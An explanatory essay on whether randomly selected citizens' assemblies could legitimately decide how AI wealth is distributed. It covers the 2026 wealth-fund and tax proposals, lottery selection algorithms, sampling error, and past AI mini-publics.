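# Can randomly selected citizens' assemblies legitimately settle how AI gains are distributed?

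## What citizens' assemblies are, what AI gains are, and what there is to decide

A citizens' assembly is a group of about 40 to 200 people, chosen by lottery to match the population, who hear evidence on a public question, deliberate and vote on recommendations. Political theorists use the term "sortition" for filling public roles by lottery, and ancient Athens filled most of its offices that way. The modern version has spread since the 1980s. *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, published by DemocracyNext, a non-profit institute that promotes assemblies, reports over 600 uses and reproduces an OECD count of 733 lottery-based processes between 1986 and October 2023. Their subjects have ranged from abortion and same-sex marriage to town planning and climate policy.

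AI gains are the profits, share values, tax revenue and productivity growth from artificial intelligence. In 2026 American politicians and AI companies began proposing detailed plans for sharing them. In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI called its own ideas "early and exploratory" and invited others to choose among them "through the democratic process", without specifying which process. A vote in Congress or a referendum would qualify, and some campaigners want a citizens' assembly to set the terms. Whether an assembly could do so legitimately depends on what such a body does, what exactly there is to settle, and what "legitimately" means.

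### One assembly from start to finish

Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, is a useful example to follow because much of its work concerned who should pay for what. Six House of Commons committees commissioned it and wrote its remit, which is the question an assembly must answer and the limits on what it may recommend. The question was how the UK should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. Parliament had already put that target into law, so members could debate only how to meet it.

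The organisers posted invitations to 30,000 randomly chosen households. They then held a second lottery among the people who replied, choosing 110 members so that the group matched the population on age, gender, ethnicity, education, region, urban or rural home, and concern about climate change. Practitioners call this matching "stratification" and usually use an algorithm to make the draw. Members received £150 a weekend plus travel and lodging, because unpaid assemblies tend to lose people who cannot afford to miss work.

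108 people took part over six weekends between January and May, first in Birmingham and then, once the pandemic arrived, by video. Academics and advocates of rival policies first gave short talks, and members questioned them. The subject was too large for everyone to cover, so for part of the time the organisers split the members into three groups, one on travel, one on energy in the home, and one on food, land and shopping. Members held most of their discussions at small tables, each with a facilitator who had to stay neutral and stop talkative members from taking over. Then they voted by secret ballot. Four in five, for instance, backed taxes that rise as people fly more often and further.

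The report came out that September with more than 50 recommendations and went to the committees. Ministers had not commissioned the assembly and had promised it nothing. By contrast, when Ireland's parliament set up an assembly in 2016, its resolution committed the government to respond to every recommendation and to give a timetable for any referendum it accepted.

National assemblies commonly have 100 to 150 members and meet for four to ten weekends over several months. Local ones tend to be smaller and quicker. Climate Assembly UK cost about £520,000, while France's climate convention, which had 150 members and met for seven weekends, cost more than €5 million. Some plans for AI involve trillions of dollars, so even the French cost is not a serious objection to holding an assembly.

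A citizens' assembly is one kind of mini-public, the general name for any deliberating group chosen by lottery. Other kinds look similar but do different jobs. A citizens' jury follows much the same procedure with a dozen to a few dozen people over a few days. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in the late 1980s, a random sample of people answer a survey, receive a briefing, talk in small groups and answer the survey again. The poll measures how their opinions change, and they write no joint recommendations. This difference matters when there is money to divide, because a deliberative poll can find that informed people like both a cash dividend and better hospitals, whereas an assembly given a fixed sum has to choose.

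In a referendum, every voter has a say, but nobody has to hear any evidence first, and voters usually choose between two options that somebody else wrote. An elected parliament sits for years and covers every subject, so its members can compromise on a tax in exchange for a road, and voters can remove them at the next election. Members of a citizens' assembly go home after the vote, and much of the opposition to giving them power stems from the fact that nobody can punish them for a bad decision. Supporters emphasize that assembly members also can't be influenced by campaign donations, since they don't run for office.

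### The proposals of 2026

Most of the plans involve an AI wealth fund, a public fund that would hold shares in AI companies, or revenue from them, and pay out or spend the returns. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* lays out the case for one: machines will create a growing part of all value and labour a shrinking part, so income will flow to whoever owns the machines, and the remedy is to spread the ownership.

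OpenAI proposed its version, the Public Wealth Fund, in April 2026. It would give "every citizen" a stake in AI-driven growth, including people with no investments. OpenAI and the Trump administration later discussed a voluntary scheme in which companies would donate shares to the federal government. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) reported industry guesses of 1% to 5%. By July the figure for OpenAI was 5%, with the hope that other laboratories would match it, though Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary.

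Administration officials had at least two ideas for what to do with any shares. *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use them to seed Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has suggested both a national fund and universal capital accounts, which would give priority to people whose jobs AI threatens.

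Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, is much larger and is compulsory. According to his summary, it would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, of 50% of the equity of every company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. Companies that also run other businesses would have to split off the AI part within 90 days. The fund would pay out 5% of its market value each year. Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the public should share in wealth that a public resource creates, because AI models were trained on books, songs, code and conversations that millions of people made, mostly without payment.

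An AI dividend is a regular cash payment to each person out of such a fund. Alaska already makes similar payments from oil revenue. It has saved this revenue in its Permanent Fund since 1976 and has paid residents from the fund since 1982. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, put the fund's value at $91 billion and the 2026 payment at $1,200, down from a peak of more than $3,200 in 2022.

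Sen. Bernie Sanders's office promised a similar amount, "more than $1,000" a year for everyone in America, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. That figure is narrowly correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,023 each for about 342 million people. If the shares lost half their value, the cheque would be about $510. The voluntary plan would pay much less. If half of these companies is worth $7 trillion, a 5% stake in them would be worth $700 billion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each person about $100, and a 1% stake would give about $20.

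There are two problems with the $1,000 payment. First, the bill would use the payout for direct payments and for "other measures" such as health care, education and housing, but a $1,000 cheque for everyone uses nearly all of the $350 billion, so at least in the first years the payout could fund only one or the other. Second, the fund needs a source of cash. Munis (2026), in *Make AI work for ordinary people*, pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable, and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, told Mueller that he expected no normal dividends from such firms "for a very long time". A fund that must pay out 5% of its value every year and receives no dividends has to borrow or sell shares. If it sells a twentieth of its holding each year, the public's 50% stake falls to about 30% after ten years (0.5 × 0.95¹⁰), and the public's votes in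 the companies shrink with it. The public could use those votes to make the companies pay dividends, but this would slow the companies' investment.

Sanders argues that the public cannot lose money in a crash because it will not have bought the shares. That is true for the Treasury, but a household that has come to count on the cheque could still lose income.

Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier share the senator's aims but object to public ownership itself. They argued in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) that a government holding half of the AI industry would want its shares to rise, and so would be tempted to relax regulation, tolerate the exploitation of workers and hold down competition. They cite Norway, whose oil-funded wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies but has not, in their view, steered them towards greener policies.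 The British magazine Prospect made the same point about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for whom giving up a 5% stake might be an inexpensive way to guard against regulation.

The objection has force, but it also applies to a tax to some extent, since a Treasury that taxes AI revenue gains when revenue grows. The fund has more at stake, however. Suppose a new safety rule cuts AI share prices by a tenth. A $7 trillion fund immediately loses $700 billion on paper, equal to two years of payouts. Under a 3% tax on revenue, the government loses 3% of whatever sales the rule prevents. The bill instructs the fund's managers to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, but it leaves them to decide what to do when solvency and safety conflict.

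Nathan Sanders and Schneier would rather tax the companies and have governments build public AI models to compete with theirs. Several tax plans had already been proposed. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) described a House bill from three Democrats that would charge large AI companies the greater of 2% of the value of their tokens (the small units of data that AI models process) or 3% of their AI revenue. Those rates would apply while unemployment is at or below 5%, and would increase as unemployment rose above that. The money would create jobs in construction, infrastructure and care. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models.

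None of this had become law by October 2026. Sanders was the only official sponsor of his bill when it appeared in June, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Altman told Sanders that he agreed with public equity but could not support 50%. As for the voluntary plan, NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reported that it was unclear how companies could legally hand over the shares, and Axios thought this would probably require an act of Congress. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic. On 7 October, Cameron's *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026) still described the AI wealth fund as an idea in circulation. But Schena cited a June survey in which about seven in ten Americans favoured making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund.

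### Five decisions

"How should we distribute the gains from AI?" is too big a question for any body to vote on. It breaks into five smaller ones:

1. How much to take, and from whom.
2. By what instrument: a tax in cash, a tax in shares, a donation, a purchase.
3. Who is eligible to benefit.
4. In what form they benefit: cash, services or saving.
5. Who runs the fund or the programme.

The proposals answer some of these in detail and barely touch others.

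| | Sanders bill | Voluntary equity plan | House tax bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much, from whom | 50% of equity, from companies with $200 million or more in AI sales | Perhaps 1% to 5% of equity, from willing companies | 2% of token value or 3% of revenue, from large AI companies; more if unemployment rises |
| Instrument | One-time tax in shares | Donation of shares | Yearly tax in cash |
| Who is eligible | Everyone in America | Every citizen, or children with accounts | People who need work or care |
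| Form | Cash and services | Undecided; possibly saving | Jobs and services |
| Who runs it | Seven-member commission | Undecided | Federal government |

Eligibility has had the least attention and may be the hardest of the five. The voluntary plan would benefit "every citizen" in OpenAI's wording, while the senator's office promised money to "everyone in America", which includes millions of immigrants who are not citizens. If AI is built on the collective knowledge of humanity, as the senator argues, a novelist in Lagos has as good a claim as one in Vermont, but the bill would pay only people in America. It is also not obvious that everyone should receive the same amount. Equal payments suit a scheme that returns common property to its owners, while Anthropic's accounts, which would favour people in threatened jobs, suit one that compensates for harm. Economists cannot determine which of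 these purposes the scheme should serve.

The answers also constrain one another. Putting shares into Trump Accounts settles eligibility (children) and form (saving) as well as the instrument. A high annual cash payout reduces the holding, and with it the public's votes. If an assembly received only one of the five decisions, the other four might already have largely determined the outcome.

Some of the questions are technical, such as how a fund would earn income and what would happen if its companies failed, both of which are on Schena's list for a would-be fund. Members would rely heavily on expert advice to answer these. Other questions are about what people owe each other. Most of the five decisions involve both kinds of question. Choosing 50% over 5%, for example, depends on a forecast of how investors would react and on a view of what the public is due.

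The Sanders bill is precise on the fifth decision. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a list that Congress supplies, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The bill includes seats for labour, fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety, but none for a citizen chosen by lot, although Sanders argues for the bill by saying that workers, parents and teachers must decide the future of AI.

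### How much authority, and by what right

A citizens' assembly can have one of four degrees of authority. The least powerful kind, such as Climate Assembly UK, makes recommendations that an elected body can accept or reject. The second kind sets the agenda by choosing which questions others must take up. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of citizens drawn by lot has picked the topics for further assemblies since 2019. The third kind drafts a measure that a parliament or referendum then approves or rejects. British Columbia gave 160 citizens chosen by lottery this power in 2004. The voting system they designed went straight to a referendum, where 57.7% of voters supported it, short of the 60% required. The most powerful kind makes the decision itself, and its vote takes effect without anyone else's consent. Athens did this in the fourth century BC, when panels drawn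 by lot voted on changes to the laws, but modern governments have almost never allowed it for national policy.

A government can give an assembly different degrees of authority over different decisions. Congress itself could set the size and type of a levy, ask an assembly to draft eligibility rules for voters to approve or reject in a referendum, and let a standing panel decide each year how to split the payout between cash and services. The case for using randomly selected citizens may be strong for one of these tasks and weak for another.

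Justifying each step up the scale is a question of legitimacy, a word with two meanings. Normative legitimacy is the right to decide for others. Perceived legitimacy is people's acceptance of a body's decisions as rightful. Philosophers argue about the first, and surveys and experiments can measure the second. A body can have either one without the other. A court may have the right to decide a case even if nobody believes it does, and people may accept a strongman's decisions as rightful even if he has no right to make them.

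An assembly that only advises needs little legitimacy, actual or perceived, because someone with a mandate still has to act on its recommendations. An assembly that took half of a company's shares, or told one group of people that they would get nothing, would need a lot of both kinds. The surveys that DemocracyNext cites in favour of assemblies bear only on perceived legitimacy. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, an average of 77% of respondents in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States said it was important for governments to create assemblies. In a 2021 survey by Sciences Po, a Paris university, majorities of 55% to 71% in four European countries thought governments should have to carry out what assemblies recommend. Respondents in both surveys were judging assemblies in general, before any assembly's decision had cost them money.

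## How members are drawn and whom they represent

Supporters say that a citizens' assembly can represent the public because its members resemble the public. But participation is voluntary, and most people ignore their invitations. Organisers therefore use two lotteries to build a cross-section of the country from the unusual minority who volunteer.

### From 30,000 letters to 110 members

The first lottery decides who receives an invitation. According to Climate Assembly UK's *The path to net zero*, the organisers took 80% of their 30,000 addresses at random from Royal Mail's national list and 20% from the most deprived areas, where fewer people tend to reply. Any permanent resident aged 16 or over at those addresses could volunteer, except politicians and a few other political insiders. The invitations drew 1,748 volunteers, a normal response rate for the UK (5.8%), and 1,727 of them entered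 the second lottery.

The list organisers draw from determines who can be selected. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*, point out that electoral registers can miss immigrants, homeless people and non-voters. An American assembly drawn from the voter rolls would have no non-citizen members, even when deciding whether non-citizens should receive an AI dividend. An address list would include most non-citizens, but not people without an address.

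The British pool of volunteers was not representative of the population. Scientific American's *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy* reports that 63% of the volunteers had reached the highest level of education, compared with 27% of the population, and that people worried about the climate were also over-represented. A simple random draw of 110 members from this pool would have included about 69 people with that level of education, while a representative panel needs about 30.

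Organisers correct for this with quotas, which fix how many seats each group gets. Climate Assembly UK had quotas for seven traits, and 29.6% of its members were highly educated. Quotas work by giving volunteers very different chances of a seat. In this assembly, highly educated volunteers had about a 3% chance on average, and other volunteers had about 12%.

The seventh trait was concern about climate change, which the organisers matched to an opinion poll. The 14% of the public who were "not very" or "not at all" concerned got 19 of the 108 seats, slightly more than their share. But people who were "not at all concerned", 5% of the public, got only three seats instead of five, probably because so few of them volunteered. An assembly on AI gains may have the same trouble recruiting people who think the state should leave company profits alone, since they have little reason to give up their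 weekends to decide how to distribute those profits.

### The fairest lottery

A huge number of different panels of 110 could meet the quotas, so organisers need a rule for choosing one. The usual rule used to be a "greedy" algorithm, which adds volunteers one at a time, each from whichever category is most short of people, and starts again if it gets stuck. Computer scientists working with the Sortition Foundation, the non-profit that recruited Climate Assembly UK's members, simulated thousands of draws for ten real assemblies. In nine of them, the greedy algorithm gave some volunteers almost no chance of being chosen (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021, *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*). In the British pool the average chance was 6.4%, but the volunteers least likely to be chosen had a chance below 0.03%. These volunteers tended to combine several over-represented traits.

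The team's own algorithm, LEXIMIN, assigns a probability to each panel that meets the quotas. It sets these probabilities to give the volunteer least likely to be chosen the greatest possible chance, then does the same for the second-least likely, and so on. A random draw using these probabilities picks the panel. With the same pool and quotas, LEXIMIN raises the lowest chance of selection from under 0.03% to 2.6%.

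For example, nine people might volunteer for a panel of two that must contain one man and one woman, and one member with a degree and one without.

| Volunteers | Greedy algorithm | LEXIMIN | Every valid panel equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 women with degrees | 1 in 12 each | 1 in 6 each | 1 in 8 each |
| 1 man without a degree | 1 in 3 | 2 in 3 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 men with degrees | 1 in 3 each | 1 in 6 each | 1 in 4 each |
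| 2 women without degrees | 1 in 3 each | 1 in 6 each | 1 in 4 each |

A woman with a degree can serve only alongside the one man without a degree. The greedy algorithm starts with a scarce group, such as the three men, and picks the man without a degree a third of the time. The four women with degrees split that third equally, so each has a 1 in 12 chance. LEXIMIN picks him two-thirds of the time, which gives each of the four women a 1 in 6 chance. The other four volunteers also have a 1 in 6 chance each, and no lottery that respects the quotas can give everyone more than 1 in 6.

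No computer could list all the valid panels for a real assembly, but Flanigan and colleagues rely on a theorem which implies that a fairest lottery needs only a small number of them. Their program starts with a few panels, finds the fairest lottery over those, adds the panel that would improve it most, and repeats until no panel helps. This took 67 minutes for the British pool on an ordinary computer. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (Flanigan and Volić, 2026) reports that organisers used Panelot, a free website that offers the method, to draw 1,071 assemblies in 2024 and 2025.

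Theorists of sortition value equal chances, and some regard them as the best argument for using a lottery. A visible lottery also protects an assembly against the suspicion that somebody hand-picked its members. *Mini-Public Selection* (Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia, 2023) describes how a rogue employee recruited seven members of the Irish Citizens' Assembly through personal connections, which gave opponents of its recommendations a reason to question them. For an assembly in Michigan, organisers turned LEXIMIN's result into a list of 1,000 panels numbered 000 to 999 and drew the three digits live from lottery machines. Each volunteer could look up how many of the panels included them. Organisers of an assembly that will allocate billions of dollars should probably do the same.

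### Who sits with whom, who lies and who leaves

LEXIMIN controls each person's chance of a seat but not who sits with whom. In the example, it could always pair the first man with a degree with the first woman without one, and the second man with the second woman, and everyone would still have the same chance of a seat. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) argues that this is a weakness, because LEXIMIN's lotteries contain few panels and can make some volunteers' selection depend heavily on whether certain others are selected.

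Their alternative, MAXENTROPY, makes every valid panel equally likely, as in the last column of the table. It is easy to explain to a politician as drawing names from a hat, discarding the panel if it breaks a quota, and trying again. Doing this literally would take far too long, so the algorithm gets the same result by counting valid panels. It worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. The volunteers least likely to be chosen have a lower chance than under LEXIMIN (1 in 8 instead of 1 in 6 in the example), but groups without a quota are better represented. When de Azevedo and Gölz removed one set of quotas, such as age, MAXENTROPY's panels still met it more often than LEXIMIN's. A second version lets organisers set each person's chance of selection first and randomises everything else.

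Quotas also give people a reason to lie about themselves. If one of the two men with degrees in the example hides his degree, his chance of selection under LEXIMIN rises from 1 in 6 to 1 in 3. Flanigan and Volić note that keeping chances as equal as possible limits what a liar can gain, and de Azevedo and Gölz proved that in large pools MAXENTROPY resists such lies about as well as any method can. But some incentive to lie always remains. Organisers can check volunteers' ages or addresses but not their opinions, so seats reserved for opponents of redistribution would be the easiest to get by lying.

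Some members drop out after they are selected. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) examined 25 American and Canadian assemblies and found higher dropout rates among young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in insecure housing and people with the least education. A $1,000 dividend would matter a lot to many of them. The paper proposes using data from past assemblies to estimate how likely each member is to leave, then choosing stand-ins who would best restore the quotas on average. In tests on real data, this kept panels more representative than the usual methods did and needed fewer stand-ins. Climate Assembly UK took a simpler precaution by adding five seats for groups that were very small or likely to lose members. Of its 108 members, 103 attended the final weekend.

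### What quotas cannot fix

Quotas can only correct for traits that organisers measure, so a panel can match the population on age, region and education and still consist almost entirely of people who trust public institutions enough to reply to an invitation. About 94% of the invitation letters for Climate Assembly UK produced no volunteer, which is typical. Spada and Peixoto found a median acceptance rate of 4% among 343 cases in an OECD database. According to research they cite, some people refuse because they avoid public meetings or have no time, while others feel alienated from politics or expect the assembly to change nothing.

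Suppose that half the public trusts the government and half does not, and that 8% of the first group and 4% of the second accept an invitation. The overall response is 6%, about what Climate Assembly UK got, but two-thirds of the pool of people who accept trust the government. Suppose also that 63% of people who trust the government support a state-run AI wealth fund, while only 33% of the others do. Support is 48% among the public but 53% in the pool, so a typical panel drawn from the pool would approve a fund that the public would reject. A larger panel would not help, because it would only match the biased pool more closely. Quotas for age or education would help only to the extent that trust varies with them.

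The real numbers for trust and AI funds could be quite different, and the bias could run the other way. For example, people who distrust the government might like a cash dividend because officials would have no say in how they spend it. Organisers could add quotas for trust and for views on redistribution, as Climate Assembly UK did for climate concern. An assembly on AI gains should have both. But the choice of traits is political, and each new quota based on opinion gives applicants another opportunity to lie about their views.

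The other approach is to persuade more people to accept. *How representative is it really?* is an exchange of letters on this between Kyle Redman, who designs and runs assemblies, and Spada and Peixoto. Redman favours better pay (he mentions a proposal for an Australian assembly that would pay A$3,000 for eight weekend meetings) and thinks people will accept more often once they see assemblies having an effect. Spada and Peixoto doubt that this is enough. In the OECD data, acceptance rates were 10% and 7.5% for two assemblies in Ireland, which has used them repeatedly, but 44% for one in Georgia, which had almost no experience of them. Even compulsion may not solve the problem. Jury service is mandatory in the United States, but juries there still tend to be whiter, older and more educated than the population.

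### How often a fair draw produces the wrong majority

Now suppose that everyone who receives an invitation accepts, nobody lies and nobody leaves. Chance alone can still give an assembly a majority that the public does not have. If a share p of the public favours a scheme and organisers draw n people at random, the probability that exactly k of them favour it is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k people from n. Adding this up for every k below n/2 gives the probability that a majority of the panel opposes a scheme that most of the public supports.

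| Panel size | 52% of public in favour | 55% in favour | 60% in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 34% | 21% | 7% |
| 100 | 31% | 13% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 10% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

When 52% of the public favours a scheme, almost a third of 100-member panels have a majority against it, and another 7% split evenly. The top row also matters because Spada and Peixoto report that the median mini-public in the OECD database has 40 members.

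Stratification reduces this error, but usually not by much. In a simple random draw, the variance of the share of members in favour is p(1 − p)/n. If each group h makes up a share w of the population and gets that share of the seats, and a proportion pₕ of the group favours the scheme, the variance falls to

[p(1 − p) − Σ w(pₕ − p)²] / n

The gain from quotas therefore depends on how much support differs between the groups. If 62% of one half of the population and 42% of the other half favour the scheme, quotas for the two halves cut the risk of a wrong majority in a panel of 100 from 31% to about 30%. Even if support is 82% in one half and 22% in the other, the risk only falls to about 27%. Organisers could remove the risk with a quota on the opinion itself, giving 52 seats to supporters and 48 to opponents, but the panel's opening majority would then just repeat the result of the poll used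 to set the quota.

These figures describe members' opinions when they arrive, and deliberation may change those opinions. But the figures still limit what a close vote can show. If an assembly of 100 votes 52 to 48 to pay an AI dividend to non-citizens, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so support among an equally well-informed public could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. Even this range assumes that the whole public would have changed its mind in the same way as the members. A vote of 75 to 25 is much better evidence of public support. Redistribution often divides people fairly evenly, so an assembly on AI gains should expect some close votes, and a government should not treat those as the public's decision.

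### Are assemblies representative enough?

Spada and Peixoto, who support mini-publics and have worked on them, conclude that organisers should stop claiming that these bodies represent the population. They cite small panels, incomplete lists, refusals and the influence members have on each other. A persuasive speaker or an unlucky mix of people can sway the whole group, so a second assembly with the same brief might decide differently. They also reject the idea that quotas make a small panel representative, because covering every combination of four traits with five categories each, plus gender, takes at least 5⁴ × 2 = 1,250 people.

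Redman's main reply is that well-run assemblies require more than a 51% majority. He would require 80% support for a recommendation to pass, as several official guides also suggest. This deals with sampling error, because a scheme that most of the public opposes has practically no chance of starting with 80 supporters out of 100. But it also blocks popular schemes. In the June survey, about seven in ten Americans wanted AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund. If a random panel of 100 voted as the public answered, it would reach 80% only about 2% of the time. Spada and Peixoto object that the rule favours the status quo. For AI gains, that means the companies' current owners keep them. They add that a high threshold cannot make up for missing people, since a panel may agree almost unanimously because nobody was there to make the opposing case.

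In his other, more modest defence, Redman accepts that assemblies are "broadly representative – just not statistically representative", but says they still do better than ordinary consultations. GLOBALCIT's *Representing European citizens* similarly argues that a stratified lottery is likely to match the make-up of society more closely than a parliamentary election does. On gender, at least, this is clearly right, since women held only 27% of seats in national parliaments worldwide in 2024. The comparison with consultations is less certain. Spada and Peixoto know of only one study that compared random and open invitations in otherwise similar processes, and it found little difference in who was included.

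Running several independent assemblies on the same question and combining the results would reduce both sampling error and group effects. Spada and Peixoto discuss this option cautiously. As far as they know, nobody has tried it, and they warn that it would be expensive, although ten assemblies at Climate Assembly UK's price would cost only about £5 million. Combining the results is a harder problem, because each assembly may write different proposals. This would matter less if every assembly ranked the same short list, such as different splits of a fund's payout between cash and services.

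They prefer two more modest uses of sortition. An assembly can include people who are usually left out, for instance by reserving seats for renters when a city's planning meetings attract mostly homeowners and developers. It can also stop organised minorities from taking over a consultation. When the Obama White House invited the public to submit questions online and vote on them, seven of the ten most popular questions about the budget concerned legalising marijuana, after a lobby group's campaign. An AI company or a trade union could flood an open consultation on AI wealth in the same way, but it could not make a lottery choose its supporters. This protection against lobbying is a good reason to consult an assembly, even if its members aren't a perfect sample. It is a weaker reason to let them make the final decision, because a panel that no lobby has captured can still, by chance, have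 a majority whose view differs from the public's.

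## Whether members can master a technical subject

To choose between a tax on revenue and public ownership of shares, members of an assembly on AI gains would need to learn how each raises money, how each affects investment and who ends up paying. Most elected politicians are not experts on this either, but they have years to learn and officials to do the calculations.

### How members learn

Organisers teach members through written briefings, talks by expert witnesses and sessions in which members question those witnesses, but they have little time to do it. In 2026 Snohomish County, in Washington State, held an assembly on how its government should use AI. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County is Showing us What Civics Looks Like* reports that members spent roughly 40 hours over three weekends discussing their shared values, hearing from experts and then comparing policies. Pop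 Stefanija and Heyman (2026), in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, describe a citizens' jury in Brussels that met for three eight-hour sessions and spent a third of that time, about one working day, on learning. The jurors also took home a folder of reading in plain language.

Some organisers add role play. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), a local radio report, describes members acting out an emergency call about a heart attack, in which an automated phone system failed to recognise how serious it was. The exercise gives members a sense of what a bad system would be like for the caller, but they still don't know how often a real one would fail. They depend on witnesses for that, which gives whoever chooses the witnesses some influence over the result.

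### How researchers measure learning

The best way to measure what members learn is to test them and a control group of similar people who did not attend, using the same factual questions before and after the assembly. If members go from 40% correct to 65%, while the control group goes from 40% to 45%, the assembly's effect is 25 − 5 = 20 percentage points. Without the control group, researchers would also credit the assembly with what people learned from the news or from seeing the questions twice.

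Guessing also distorts the scores. If each question has four possible answers, a person who knows nothing will get about 25% right. The share of answers that people actually know is roughly

(score − 0.25) / 0.75

so a score of 40% means that they know about 20% of the answers, and a score of 65% means that they know about 53%.

Tests of this kind have found that people learn. In a Danish deliberation on whether to adopt the European single currency, participants' knowledge of the issue increased, and Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions* reports that a follow-up survey three months later found the increase had lasted. But most of the evidence from mini-publics on AI is weaker, because it consists of what members said about the experience. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the final report of a Swiss assembly, reports that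 members gave high marks for neutrality (9.8 out of 11 for the organisers) and left with a more favourable view of AI. It gives no factual test scores, so it is unclear how much they learned.

Changes of opinion are easier to find in the published results than changes in knowledge, and some are large. In 2012 the Japanese government held a deliberative poll on nuclear power with 285 participants. According to PA Times' *Energy Solutions*, support for abandoning nuclear power was 32.6% at the start, 41.1% after participants had read the briefing material, and 46.7% after the discussions. About 60% of the shift came before the forum began. The poll had no control group, so other influences may have contributed. A later experiment in Tanzania separated the effects of information and discussion more rigorously. A change of opinion does not prove learning, because people can change their minds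 for bad reasons, and they can also learn a great deal and keep the opinion they had.

Even a good factual test measures only whether members remember what the organisers taught them. This matters for AI gains because a member could get full marks on how a wealth fund works and still have no idea what OpenAI's shares will be worth in 2035.

### What mini-publics on AI have recommended

Several mini-publics have already dealt with AI, though none had the distribution of its economic gains as its main subject.

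| | Members | Time | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 | Four days | AI in general; members chose the issues | 20 proposals |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | 40 selected, 29 took part | About 40 hours | How the county government should use AI | 35 recommendations |
| Ireland, 2024 | 24 | September to December | AI in health care | 25 recommendations |
| Brussels | About 20 | Three eight-hour sessions | How an AI system should ration electricity in a shortage | Ranked lists of households and values, with conditions |

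The Irish jury was the most specific about institutions. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* reports that the jury wanted a regulator, set up by law, to license AI systems, monitor them, penalise breaches and publish reports on compliance. It also wanted a separate commissioner to handle public complaints, and plans to protect patients if an AI system fails. A health ministry could start drafting a law from these proposals. The jury left open how much the two bodies would cost and whether existing regulators could do the work.

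Snohomish County's members also produced several rules that officials could apply with little further work. For example, staff should disclose when they have used AI to answer a resident's email, and a human should always make the final decision. Each proposal needed 80% support to pass. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* says that 40 residents approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, but KNKX counted only 29 residents at the meetings. Barrett and Greene explain that organisers chose 40 people, most of whom took part.

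The members had more trouble with numbers. One group proposed that the county stop using any AI system that an audit found to have an error rate above 15%, while others preferred a limit closer to 5%. Neither figure makes sense for every system. The county uses AI in licence plate cameras and staff training software. If the cameras read 10,000 plates a day, a 5% error rate means 500 misread plates, whereas the same rate in training software might do little harm. County staff could have explained how each tool performs, but the county executive kept them out of the assembly to protect its independence. Members sensibly addressed their lack of expertise by recommending an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees that would classify each system by risk and decide how to audit it.

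The proposal closest to the subject of AI gains narrowly failed. It called for the county to use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace "an entire department or position class". It got 79% support, which would be 23 of the 29 members if all of them voted, one short of the 24 it needed. Jessica Rhodes, a member who called herself "very against AI", told KNKX that the county could not justify keeping every employee while paying for a system that did their work. She had identified a real trade-off between protecting jobs and saving taxpayers' money, but the assembly did not have to say who should receive the savings.

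The Swiss assembly came closer to answering that question. The EPFL AI Center, part of a federal technology institute in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. Members spent the first day and the second morning mainly learning. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the centre, explained how AI works and what data, computing power and energy it needs. Two members of the national parliament discussed regulation and data security. Assembly members then identified eight groups of issues, cut them to five, and drafted and approved their proposals on the fourth day.

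One of the five issues was how to prepare for changes in the world of work. Members asked the government to "tax or levy providers that generate lasting job losses because of AI", adapt unemployment insurance and help people change careers. They also wanted employers' associations and unions to put some of their funds into retraining.

The levy rests on the clear principle that whoever causes the harm should pay for it. But a finance ministry could not collect the levy as written. "Providers" might mean the companies that sell AI or the employers that use it. Someone would have to prove that AI, and not a recession or a foreign competitor, had caused a particular job loss. The proposal sets no rate and does not reserve the money for the people who lost their jobs. The American House bill on AI tokens avoids the problem of proof by raising its tax rates when national unemployment rises, whatever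 the cause. The members could probably have understood and judged that mechanism if someone had presented it, but the report describes no session on taxation.

Most of the other Swiss proposals are less precise than this one. They call for more research, more public education and more money for sport and culture, but none includes an amount or a spending cut to pay for it. The members had only four days and could choose any issue. The other three mini-publics had narrower questions, and an assembly on AI gains would need a question at least as narrow to produce something a government could enact.

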